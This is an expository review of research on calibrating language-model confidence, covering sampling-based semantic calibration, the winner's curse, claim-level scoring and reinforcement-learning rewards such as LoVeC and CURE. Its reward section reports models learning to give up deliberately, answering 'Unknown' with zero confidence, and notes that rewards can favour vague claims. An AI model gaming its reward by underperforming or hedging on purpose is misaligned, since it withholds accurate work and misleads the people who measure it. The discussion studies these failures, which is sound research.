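**The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answer.** A model writes one token at a time, so to answer "Paris" less often it has to change its probabilities from the first token on. Let g be the probability that a given opening leads to a "Paris" answer. To multiply the weight of all such answers by c, the model must multiply the probability of each opening by 1 + (c − 1)g and then rescale. Going from 70% to 60% requires a c of about 0.64. Before rescaling, an opening that always leads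 to "Paris" is multiplied by 0.64, and one that leads there half the time by 0.82. The model can do this only if it has a good estimate of g before it has written the answer.

The theory therefore predicts that a model will be semantically calibrated when it can estimate, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among different meanings, even if it can't identify the correct one. Base models that reply in a word or a sentence should usually meet this condition. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, even a base model may not meet it, because the model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory makes no prediction about models trained by reinforcement learning or on people's preferences, because their training doesn't minimize log loss.

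The argument covers only confidence calibration, the weakest of the three kinds that Band and colleagues define. Calibrating the whole distribution would require far more adjustments than a model could easily learn, so the probabilities of the less likely answers may still be wrong. The argument also requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

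### Which models were calibrated

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues measured models from four families, with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition mathematics, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA has factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT models. They tested the base and post-trained versions of each model, with each version answering in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or with a chain of thought. In each of more than 650 evaluations, they drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, which averages over neighbouring confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

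| Version | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably calibrated | Reliably calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only base models that answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size, so the effect of size seems to depend on the format.

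Reasoning makes a base model underconfident because a vote over many samples is more accurate than a single sample, and the most common answer's share of the votes doesn't reflect this. Suppose each chain of thought reaches the right answer 70% of the time, and the mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers. With 50 samples, the most common answer will be right on nearly every question, but its share will be only about 0.7.

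To test the condition itself, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's 50 answers would be distributed. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, mainly for chains of thought and for the smallest model. The add-on can be trained without correct answers, so a developer could use it to anticipate miscalibration before labelling any data. But the evidence comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset.

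Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions at sorting user requests by intent. Five of the tuned versions were worse calibrated and three were better, with Qwen2.5 7B's ECE falling from 0.173 to 0.066. The paper's measure of confidence was approximate and differed from the one in the table, so these results don't contradict the table's pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that a given chat model is miscalibrated.

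### The winner's curse

When only a few answers are sampled, the share of the most common one tends to overstate its probability. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and someone draws ten samples, the more common answer will make up about 62% of the samples on average, although its true probability is 50%.

| Split of the ten samples | 5–5 | 6–4 | 7–3 | 8–2 | 9–1 | 10–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
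| Probability | 24.6% | 41.0% | 23.4% | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The larger share is never below 0.5, and it averages

0.246 × 0.5 + 0.410 × 0.6 + 0.234 × 0.7 + 0.088 × 0.8 + 0.020 × 0.9 + 0.002 × 1 ≈ 0.62.

If the model is right on half of such questions, it is perfectly calibrated but looks overconfident by 12 percentage points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the most frequent answer has probably been sampled more often than its true probability would predict. With two equally likely answers and n samples, the excess is about 0.40/√n, which is still 0.056 with 50 samples. Unlike the bias in binned ECE, this excess shrinks only with more samples per question, not with a larger test set. It is small when one answer clearly dominates.

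Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, propose a held-out estimate that avoids the curse. They use one half of the samples to choose the most common answer and the other half to measure its share. In the example, the second half isn't biased towards the chosen answer, so that answer's share there averages exactly 0.5. They call the resulting calibration error Sem₂-ECE. Sem₁-ECE is the ordinary version, which uses the same samples for both steps.

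The held-out estimate is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%. If we pick the most common answer among five samples, the less likely answer wins about 32% of the time, and the held-out share then estimates 40% instead of 60%. The held-out share therefore averages 54%, which is correct for the chosen answer but too low for the model's most likely answer. The ordinary share of all ten samples averages 65%, which is too high.

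A lower ECE can therefore be farther from the truth. If each of the two answers is correct on half of these questions, the model's true overconfidence is 10 percentage points. The estimate is about 15 points with the ordinary share and about 4 with the held-out share, so the held-out figure looks better but is off by six points instead of five. Wang, Xiao and colleagues work out when this happens for overconfident models. With 50 samples and two answers that hold nearly all the probability, the held-out ECE is closer to the truth only if the two probabilities are within about 9 points of each other. When they are between about 9 and 20 points apart, the held-out ECE is lower than the ordinary ECE but farther from the truth. When they are more than about 20 points apart, the two ECEs hardly differ.

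Both versions approach the true ECE, the one that unlimited samples per question would give, as the number of samples grows. Let ε be the average error in the confidences, and δ the chance that choosing from a limited number of samples changes whether the answer is right. If the true confidences have a density of at most M and there are L bins, then

|measured ECE − true ECE| ≤ δ + ε + 4√(2M(L − 1)ε).

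The last term accounts for small errors that push a confidence into the wrong bin, and it makes the bound very loose. A density on the range from 0 to 1 must reach at least 1 somewhere, so with ten bins the last term is at least 4√(18ε). This is more than 1, the largest possible ECE, unless ε is below 0.0035. If the true confidences were evenly spread, getting ε that low would take roughly 8,000 samples per question. The bound shows that the estimates converge, but it is too loose to serve as an error bar for a study with 50 samples.

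### Five commercial models on three benchmarks

Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured five commercial models from early 2026 on SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many subjects) and PopQA (questions about little-known people and things). They drew 50 answers to each question, and GPT-5.4 sorted these into classes. For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence with each answer and averaged the 50 numbers. Each cell of the table gives the ECE of the stated confidence, then the held-out ECE.

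| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 / 0.179 | 0.680 / 0.452 | 0.376 / 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.203 / 0.345 | 0.456 / 0.440 | 0.277 / 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.377 / 0.172 | 0.792 / 0.523 | 0.459 / 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.606 / 0.349 | 0.732 / 0.584 | 0.431 / 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 0.602 / 0.512 | 0.814 / 0.675 | 0.472 / 0.474 |

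The held-out shares were better calibrated than the stated confidences in 12 of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Stated confidence was better calibrated for Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, by a wide margin, and for Mistral on PopQA, by a very small one. On SimpleQA, Claude was right 48% of the time, but its most common answer had an average share of 83.5%. It consistently repeated its mistakes but stated lower confidence in them. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to stated confidence in general, because Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted a reply as 100% confident whenever their program couldn't find a number in it.

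The held-out ECE was lower than the ordinary one in all 15 cells, as the theory predicts for overconfident models. A bootstrap over questions confirmed the difference in 11 of them. On questions where the top two answers were about 9 points apart, the theory predicts an ECE difference of 0.047, and the measured differences were 0.053 to 0.055.

Over whole benchmarks, though, the held-out method lowered ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020, leaving errors of 0.17 to 0.67. The winner's curse explains very little of these models' overconfidence. Most of it comes from models repeatedly giving the same wrong answer.

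### Agreement is not correctness

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1, and drawing more samples doesn't lower it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and identifies cases by drawing 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and checking that they all mean the same. Semantic entropy can't distinguish these errors from correct answers the model is sure of, because it is zero for both. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 on other errors. Larger models made self-consistent errors at least as often as smaller ones.

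The same review describes an experiment by Ding (2026) with GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. When more than 80% of 50 samples agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time. When Ding reshuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the samples had agreed partly on a position in the list rather than on the meaning of an answer.

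This is compatible with the finding that base models are calibrated. A calibrated model can make consistent mistakes, but they must be rare, so it must be right on nearly all the questions with a share near 1. The commercial models are wrong on far too many of them. One response is to add a different signal. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) also records the probabilities of the tokens in the majority answer, which could in principle be low even when all the samples agree. Another response is to change the distribution of answers through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that bases the credit for each sampled answer on both its correctness and its agreement with the other samples, so that the model learns to be consistent when it is right.

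### Turning the classes back into multiple choice

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose among its own classes of answers. The method takes the answer to be assessed, samples a few more and groups them all by meaning. It then presents the model with a multiple-choice question that has one option per class, plus "None of the above". The confidence in the original answer is the probability the model gives to the letter of that answer's class. In the Curie example, the options would be Paris, the French Alps and none of the above, and the model could give the Alps a higher probability even though it had named Paris more often.

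Grouping keeps two wordings of the same answer from being treated as rival options. Without it, the AUROC of Qwen2.5 32B on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) fell from 0.85 to 0.74. With eight extra samples, the method gave the same model a Brier score of 0.160 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.192 for P(True). The method beat P(True) on all seven models and both question sets, and it also worked well with only two extra samples.

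These Brier scores don't show how much of the gain is in calibration rather than sharpness. Cao and colleagues also don't compare their scores with the most natural alternative, the share of samples in the largest class. The "none of the above" option lets the model reject an answer that all its samples share, but Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model avoided that option. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

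### Calibrating in the task's own terms

For some tasks, the possible answers are known in advance. For example, a model that rates a text from 0 to 4 may write "very good, so four", but only the number matters. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) convert 20 sampled replies into a distribution over such a fixed set of answers. They recalibrate the whole distribution on labelled data, then choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. They regard grouping by meaning as a special case in which the possible answers are semantic classes.

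They also propose a task calibration error, the extra loss from acting on the uncalibrated distribution instead of the calibrated one. With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for "I don't know", a model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will answer, for an average loss of 0.4, when abstaining would have given 0.3, so its task calibration error is 0.1. A model that is 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15 but a task calibration error of zero, because answering is the better choice at either probability. In the experiments, the task calibration error predicted how much recalibration would help, while ECE was mostly unrelated to the improvement.

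Recalibration produced large gains for ratings. When Qwen3 30B judged how similar two sentences were, recalibration cut its average error from 1.18 points to 0.67. It did not help when the same model had to choose between answering TriviaQA questions and abstaining. In another rating task, the recalibrated system never gave the top rating of 4, because a 3 was closer to the truth on average whenever the model favoured a 4.

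This kind of recalibration needs the same set of possible answers for every question. A rating scale meets this requirement, but open questions such as "Where did she die?" and "Which element did she discover?" have different possible answers. For open questions, Tomov and colleagues have to reduce the task to a decision with the same options each time, such as whether to answer.

### One short answer, and a test for sameness

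All these methods assume that someone can extract one short answer from each reply and decide whether two answers mean the same. That decision is difficult even for short answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the tools researchers commonly use to make it. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. A general-purpose text encoder made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs in which one answer had the key fact changed.

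Both mistakes distort confidence. If eight of ten replies mean "Paris" but the judge separates four short ones from four long ones, the largest share is 0.4 instead of 0.8. If the judge merges contradictory answers, the share is too high. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to compare the facts that answer a question. Substituting it into existing methods improved 120 of 126 results and raised the average AUROC to 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest baseline. They measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, so the effect on calibration is unknown. Nakkiran and colleagues, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues, use large language models as judges, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

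Better tools can't settle every case, because whether two answers mean the same thing sometimes depends on what the asker wants to know. "In France" is compatible with both "in Paris" and "in the French Alps", which contradict each other. If a judge groups answers whenever they are compatible, the groups can depend on the order in which it compares them. If it requires each answer to entail the other, "in France" forms its own group, and the measured confidence will be too low for someone who only wanted to know the country.

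Questions with several correct answers remain a problem, since correct answers such as polonium and radium form separate classes and split the confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) keeps every class whose sampled answers have probabilities that add up to at least 0.1, instead of only the largest class. This sum isn't itself a probability, because it counts an answer again each time it is sampled, and it is 1 or more for about a tenth of the classes.

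The method has the most difficulty with long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* points out that the theory was tested on short answers to single questions. Two paragraphs that each give eight details about Curie have the same meaning only if all eight match. If the model gives its usual version of each detail 90% of the time, independently of the others, its most common paragraph makes up only 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of its answers. That may be a fair estimate of the chance that the whole paragraph is right, but it doesn't show that the model is 90% sure of each detail.

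## Giving each claim in a long answer its own confidence

Claim-level methods split a long answer into atomic claims and give each its own probability of being true. A claim is either right or wrong, so the ordinary definition of calibration applies again.

### From a biography to a calibration error

The earlier paragraph about Marie Curie is a three-sentence biography, and the process takes four steps.

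- **Split.** A language model turns the paragraph into self-contained claims, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie".
- **Check.** A judge compares each claim with a source such as Wikipedia and marks it right or wrong.
- **Attach a confidence.** Suppose the model writes ten more biographies of Curie. The confidence in a claim can then be the share of them that support it.
- **Pool.** The claims go into bins by confidence, and the ECE formula treats each claim as one answer.

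| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 1.0 | Yes |
| She was born in 1867 | 0.9 | Yes |
| She discovered polonium | 0.8 | Yes |
| She discovered radium | 1.0 | Yes |
| She won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | 0.9 | Yes |
| That prize was for discovering radium | 0.6 | No |
| She died in Paris | 0.7 | No |
| She died in 1934 | 0.8 | Yes |

With one bin below 0.75 and one above it, the lower bin has two claims, an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0. The upper bin has six claims, an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 1. So

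ECE = (2 × 0.65 + 6 × 0.10) / 8 ≈ 0.24.

Eight claims are far too few to judge a model's calibration, so researchers pool the claims from hundreds of answers, as Band and colleagues did in their biography test.

Scoring the paragraph as a whole hides most of this error. The average confidence is 0.84 and 75% of the claims are correct, a gap of only 0.09, because overconfidence in two claims partly cancels underconfidence in the other six.

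### How claim-level results differ from whole-answer ones

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared the two levels in seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote about people from Wikipedia (Bios), answered questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described things that users had asked chatbots about (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

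The study compares five confidence measures. Two are based on agreement between samples, and three on asking the model about the claim. The table gives the ECE for Llama 3 8B in percent, first for claims and then for whole answers. The confidence of a whole answer is the average over its claims.

| Confidence in a claim | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples that support it | 10.0 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 3.0 | 11.1 / 7.8 |
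| Share of support among samples that support or contradict it | 37.4 / 35.8 | 12.6 / 11.6 | 21.9 / 22.0 |
| P(True), claim shown alone | 32.6 / 27.2 | 14.3 / 8.7 | 19.2 / 14.4 |
| P(True), claim shown in context | 35.5 / 34.0 | 11.9 / 5.6 | 12.5 / 9.5 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8 / 25.7 | 3.5 / 2.9 | 5.3 / 3.6 |

The methods in the first two rows differ only in how they treat a sample that doesn't mention the claim. If one in ten sampled biographies repeats a detail and none contradicts it, the first method gives the detail a confidence of 10% and the second gives it 100%. Other samples rarely contradict an invented detail directly, which is probably why the second method is so overconfident.

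Nearly all the errors are larger for claims than for whole answers, and the study concludes that models can look well calibrated on whole answers but be poorly calibrated on claims. Part of the difference arises because errors in opposite directions cancel within an answer. Uniform overconfidence does not cancel, which fits the second row, where the two levels hardly differ. Averaging over an answer has a stronger effect on the Brier score. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 30 independent claims a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 on the claims but about 0.008 on the whole answer, because the share of correct claims will be close to one half. The drop from 17.8% to 3.3% for the first method on Bios is therefore not evidence that the model's confidence is more reliable for whole answers than for claims.

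Claim confidences are useful even to someone who wants a single confidence for the whole answer. On Bios, asking Llama 3 8B whether its whole answer was true gave an ECE of 45.1%, compared with 27.2% for the average P(True) of the separate claims.

Larger models were much better at rating their own claims. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2 model, the ECE of the stated rating on Bios fell from 41.5% to 11.4%, while the ECE of sample agreement stayed at about 11%.

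The two kinds of confidence also make different mistakes, so combining them helps. One of the study's formulas takes a weighted average of the two and lets the weight depend on their difference, d. Written out, this amounts to

combined confidence = weighted average − 0.1 × d²,

so disagreement lowers the confidence. It brought the ECE on Bios down to 4.1%, though this required a labelled validation set to choose the weights.

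### A reward for honest confidence

Training can also teach a model to state its confidence as it writes. The basic idea comes from questions with one answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and state a confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

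reward = y − (q − y)².

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The average reward is 0.36 − (q − 0.6)², which is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.6. A reward for correctness alone averages 0.6 whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no incentive to state confidence accurately. It also encourages guessing, since a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Under the combined reward, that guess averages −0.90 if the model claims certainty and 0.0025 if it states 5%.

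If an answer has probability p of being right, the best possible average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, therefore, the squared-error term does not reduce accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. Training for correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness training, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward, which is still large. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty helped only a little, so most of the gain came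 from the reward.

The balance between the two terms affects whether a model can gain by deliberately answering wrongly with near-zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards allow this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If the squared error counts double, a model with probability p of answering correctly can get an average reward of at most 2p² − p when it tries. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever p is below one half. If the log score replaces the squared error, the model does better by giving up whenever p is below about 0.65.

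Tan and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model learned to give up. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
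| Squared error only | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Some of the answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Models don't always give such answers when the reward allows them. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, doubling the squared-error term in the reward barely affected accuracy.

Another way to prevent the problem is to train only the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and uses the log score to train the confidence that follows.

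*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the combined reward to several answers, each with its own probability, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On medical cases that can have several acceptable diagnoses, the ECE of the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 when the reward was only the number of correct answers. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

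### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

A question determines what the model has to answer, but a model writing a biography also chooses which claims to make. Rewards used to train a model on long answers therefore affect which claims it makes as well as how confident it is in them.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to put a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A model might write "She died in Paris in 1934" and add a 5. Scoring sentences avoids the splitting step but brings back the ambiguity that Huang and colleagues tried to remove, because a 5 could mean that half the sentence is right or that there is an even chance all of it is right.

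The reward averages the log score over the sentences. If c is the confidence and f is the judge's rating of how correct the sentence is, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each sentence contributes

f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c).

For a false sentence, this is −2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 and only −0.22 at 0.2. The code then rescales the result and raises it to the power 1.5, so the reward is no longer exactly proper. A model that gives a sentence a 90% chance of being right would get the most reward, on average, by stating about 92%, but both round to the same whole number on the confidence scale. A small bonus for correct sentences discourages the model from writing false ones and giving them a 0.

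Training has two stages. The model first learns the format from example answers whose scores match GPT-4o's ratings. It then goes through one of two kinds of further training:

- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A frozen copy of the original model rates the sentences, using documents about the topic.
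- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. Here both outputs have the same sentences, but one has the correct scores and the other has random wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained on about 6,300 WildHallu topics and tested on the rest, on Bios, and on PopQA, for which the models wrote longer texts instead of short answers. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first figure is ECE-M, Huang and colleagues' extension of ECE to degrees of correctness, and the second is the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, both in percent. LUQ is an earlier method that measures agreement between sampled texts.

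| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 6.0 / 9.1 | 24.1 / 1.2 | 23.7 / 4.9 |
| LUQ | 21.5 / 56.8 | 29.5 / 63.8 | 23.2 / 62.5 |
| Format training only | 15.1 / 58.8 | 26.1 / 58.9 | 27.8 / 52.6 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 8.2 / 63.1 | 11.1 / 68.7 | 5.1 / 63.0 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 5.4 / 62.1 | 6.1 / 67.4 | 4.0 / 62.6 |

The first row is another case where a low calibration error means little, because the untrained model's scores on WildHallu had almost no relation to correctness. LoVeC does well on both measures, including on the two datasets it was not trained on. It is also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it generates each answer only once.

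LoVeC's advantage over LUQ is mostly in calibration, as their correlations are fairly close. LoVeC learned from thousands of labelled answers and LUQ used none, so recalibrating LUQ might close much of the gap.

### CURE: a list of claims, then a text

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method that trains the model to produce the atomic claims itself. The model first reasons about what it knows and where it is unsure, then lists its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A program can drop the claims below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the final text from the rest, with the confidences attached. Conformal factuality adds a guarantee about the error rate of the remaining claims, which the threshold alone does not provide.

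Training Llama 3.1 8B takes three stages.

- **Well-formed claims.** The model learns the format from examples in which a larger model has corrected the confidences. Supported claims get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to make claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
- **Calibration.** DPO compares each output with a version that has the same claims but corrected confidences.
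- **Factuality.** GRPO rewards correct claims. Each correct claim earns 0.4 and each wrong one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. Outputs that break the rules from the first stage get −1. Only the words of the claims are trained at this stage, so the reward doesn't act directly on the confidences.

The abstract reports that CURE improves the accuracy of claims in biographies by up to 39.9%. This is a relative gain over a method that uses reinforcement learning to improve factuality. CURE's accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for that method, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. The relative gains over the same method were 9.4% on FactBench, a general test of factuality, and 13.6% on LongFact.

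The stages had very different effects on biographies.

| After this stage | Accuracy of claims | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Format examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Well-formed claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Calibration | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Factuality | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the calibration stage, although its training pairs differed only in their confidences and the reasoning behind them. Perhaps a model that learns to recognize its doubtful claims also makes fewer of them.

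The final model was worse calibrated on biographies than the untrained one, whose confidence Liu and Wang computed from token probabilities. They attribute this to the untrained model's low accuracy, which happened to match its uniformly low confidence. That may explain the untrained model's low ECE, but its AUROC was also slightly higher, so its confidences separated right claims from wrong ones at least as well.

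On FactBench, the calibration stage raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but left ECE at about 0.16. This may be because the corrected confidences depend on whether each claim was right. Training on them teaches the model to separate right claims from wrong ones, but no proper scoring rule trains it to give a confidence of 0.7 to claims that are right 70% of the time.

Liu and Wang tried adding a squared-error term to the factuality reward and training everything together. They call the result a failure because about 95% of the confidences were above 0.9. But on FactBench, the best version had an ECE of 0.143 and a Brier score of 0.188, compared with 0.136 and 0.195 for CURE, so the main evidence for separate stages is CURE's higher AUROC (0.667, compared with 0.621). The combined reward was also flawed because it gave each claim up to one extra point for an accurate confidence. With the same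 penalty of 0.6 per claim, a false claim with zero confidence would still add 0.4 to the reward.

### Accepting, rejecting or checking each claim

Users of a commercial model usually can't train it, but they can recalibrate its claim scores. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) extract claims with GPT-4o mini and score each one by combining the model's own confidence in it with how often it appears in other samples. They then adjust the scores on labelled data with temperature scaling, or with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift instead of a single temperature. A system can use the adjusted scores to decide whether to accept a claim, reject it, look for evidence or pass it to a person.

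Suppose leaving a wrong claim in the answer is ten times as bad as checking a claim. Checking is then worthwhile when a claim has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, so the system should check every claim with a confidence below 0.9. In the Curie table, it would check four claims and find both errors. A single confidence of 0.84 for the whole paragraph would show that something needed checking, but not which claims.

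The results are mixed. The table compares the ECE of the claim scores with the ECE of a simpler method that uses the probability of the whole response as the confidence.

| Model and dataset | Whole response | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.310 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.412 |

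In the best result, GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the claim scores were well calibrated on average but worse for identifying errors, with AUROC falling from 0.765 to 0.623. On TruthfulQA's misleading questions, GPT-4o made false claims confidently, and those claims received high scores. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions need outside evidence or cross-examination by another model.

They expect the approach to help most with long answers that mix right and wrong claims, but both datasets contain short-answer questions, and the responses averaged only about three to six claims. They measure calibration and ranking, but not whether decisions to accept or escalate improve.

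### What claim-level scores miss

The measured error depends on how the extractor splits the text into claims. An extractor could find four more true claims in the Curie paragraph: that Pierre was her husband, that he helped discover polonium, that he helped discover radium, and that she won a Nobel Prize. If each had a confidence of 1, the ECE would fall from 0.24 to 0.16 with no change in the text or the model. Extractors also make mistakes. In a small manual check, Abbasli and colleagues found them in up to about 8 to 12% of claims.

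How an answer is divided into claims also affects comparisons between methods. Liu and Wang use CURE's own list of claims, but they use a separate program to extract claims for the methods they compare it with. Some of the 18.8-point gain could come from CURE dividing its answers differently.

Claims from one answer also depend on one another. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong, so 15,000 claims from 500 biographies contain much less information than 15,000 independent ones (a later section estimates how much less). Calibrating the confidence in each claim also doesn't determine how likely the whole text is to be right. If eight claims each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how much their errors overlap. The confidences can depend on one another too. When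 Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences from a LoVeC model, its rank correlation on WildHallu fell from 57% to 43%.

Claims that a text leaves out have no confidence, so they don't affect ECE. The Curie paragraph doesn't mention her 1911 Nobel Prize, and leaving out the 1903 one too would only remove its claims from the calculation above. Detecting omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Liu and Wang use one benchmark with such lists, FactRBench, and find that CURE covers about as much as the untrained model. Coverage falls if the penalty per claim rises from 0.6 to 1, as expected, because a correct claim then scores zero and a wrong one still loses a point. They don't report coverage for the biographies, where the accuracy gain was largest.

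A model can also improve its scores by being vague. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to someone being born in 1867 and a 98% probability to them being born in the nineteenth century. All of these rewards are higher on average for the vaguer claim, even when the model's stated confidence matches those probabilities.

| Reward | "In 1867" | "In the nineteenth century" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.49 | 0.96 |
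| Log score, as in LoVeC before rescaling | −0.61 | −0.10 |
| CURE's factuality reward | 0.10 | 0.38 |

CURE's rules against irrelevant and uncheckable claims don't prevent a shift to vaguer claims, because a vaguer claim can still be relevant and checkable. LoVeC's answers kept about the same length, accuracy and variety of vocabulary after training. That is mild evidence against such a shift, which would probably have raised accuracy, but none of these checks measures precision directly.

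Measuring confidence by agreement between samples favours vague claims even without training. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, confidence measured this way was lowest in the middle of an answer, where models gave specific details about a person's life and career. It was higher at the beginning and end, and the paper suggests this is because general statements, such as that a person is famous, recur across samples.

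## Rank-calibration: asking only that more uncertainty means worse text

The calibration errors described so far compare a probability with a frequency or an average score. Many measures of uncertainty, such as semantic entropy or the logarithm of a text's probability, are not probabilities. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Xinmeng Huang, Shuo Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker requirement that such measures can meet, called rank-calibration. It requires that texts with higher uncertainty be worse on average.

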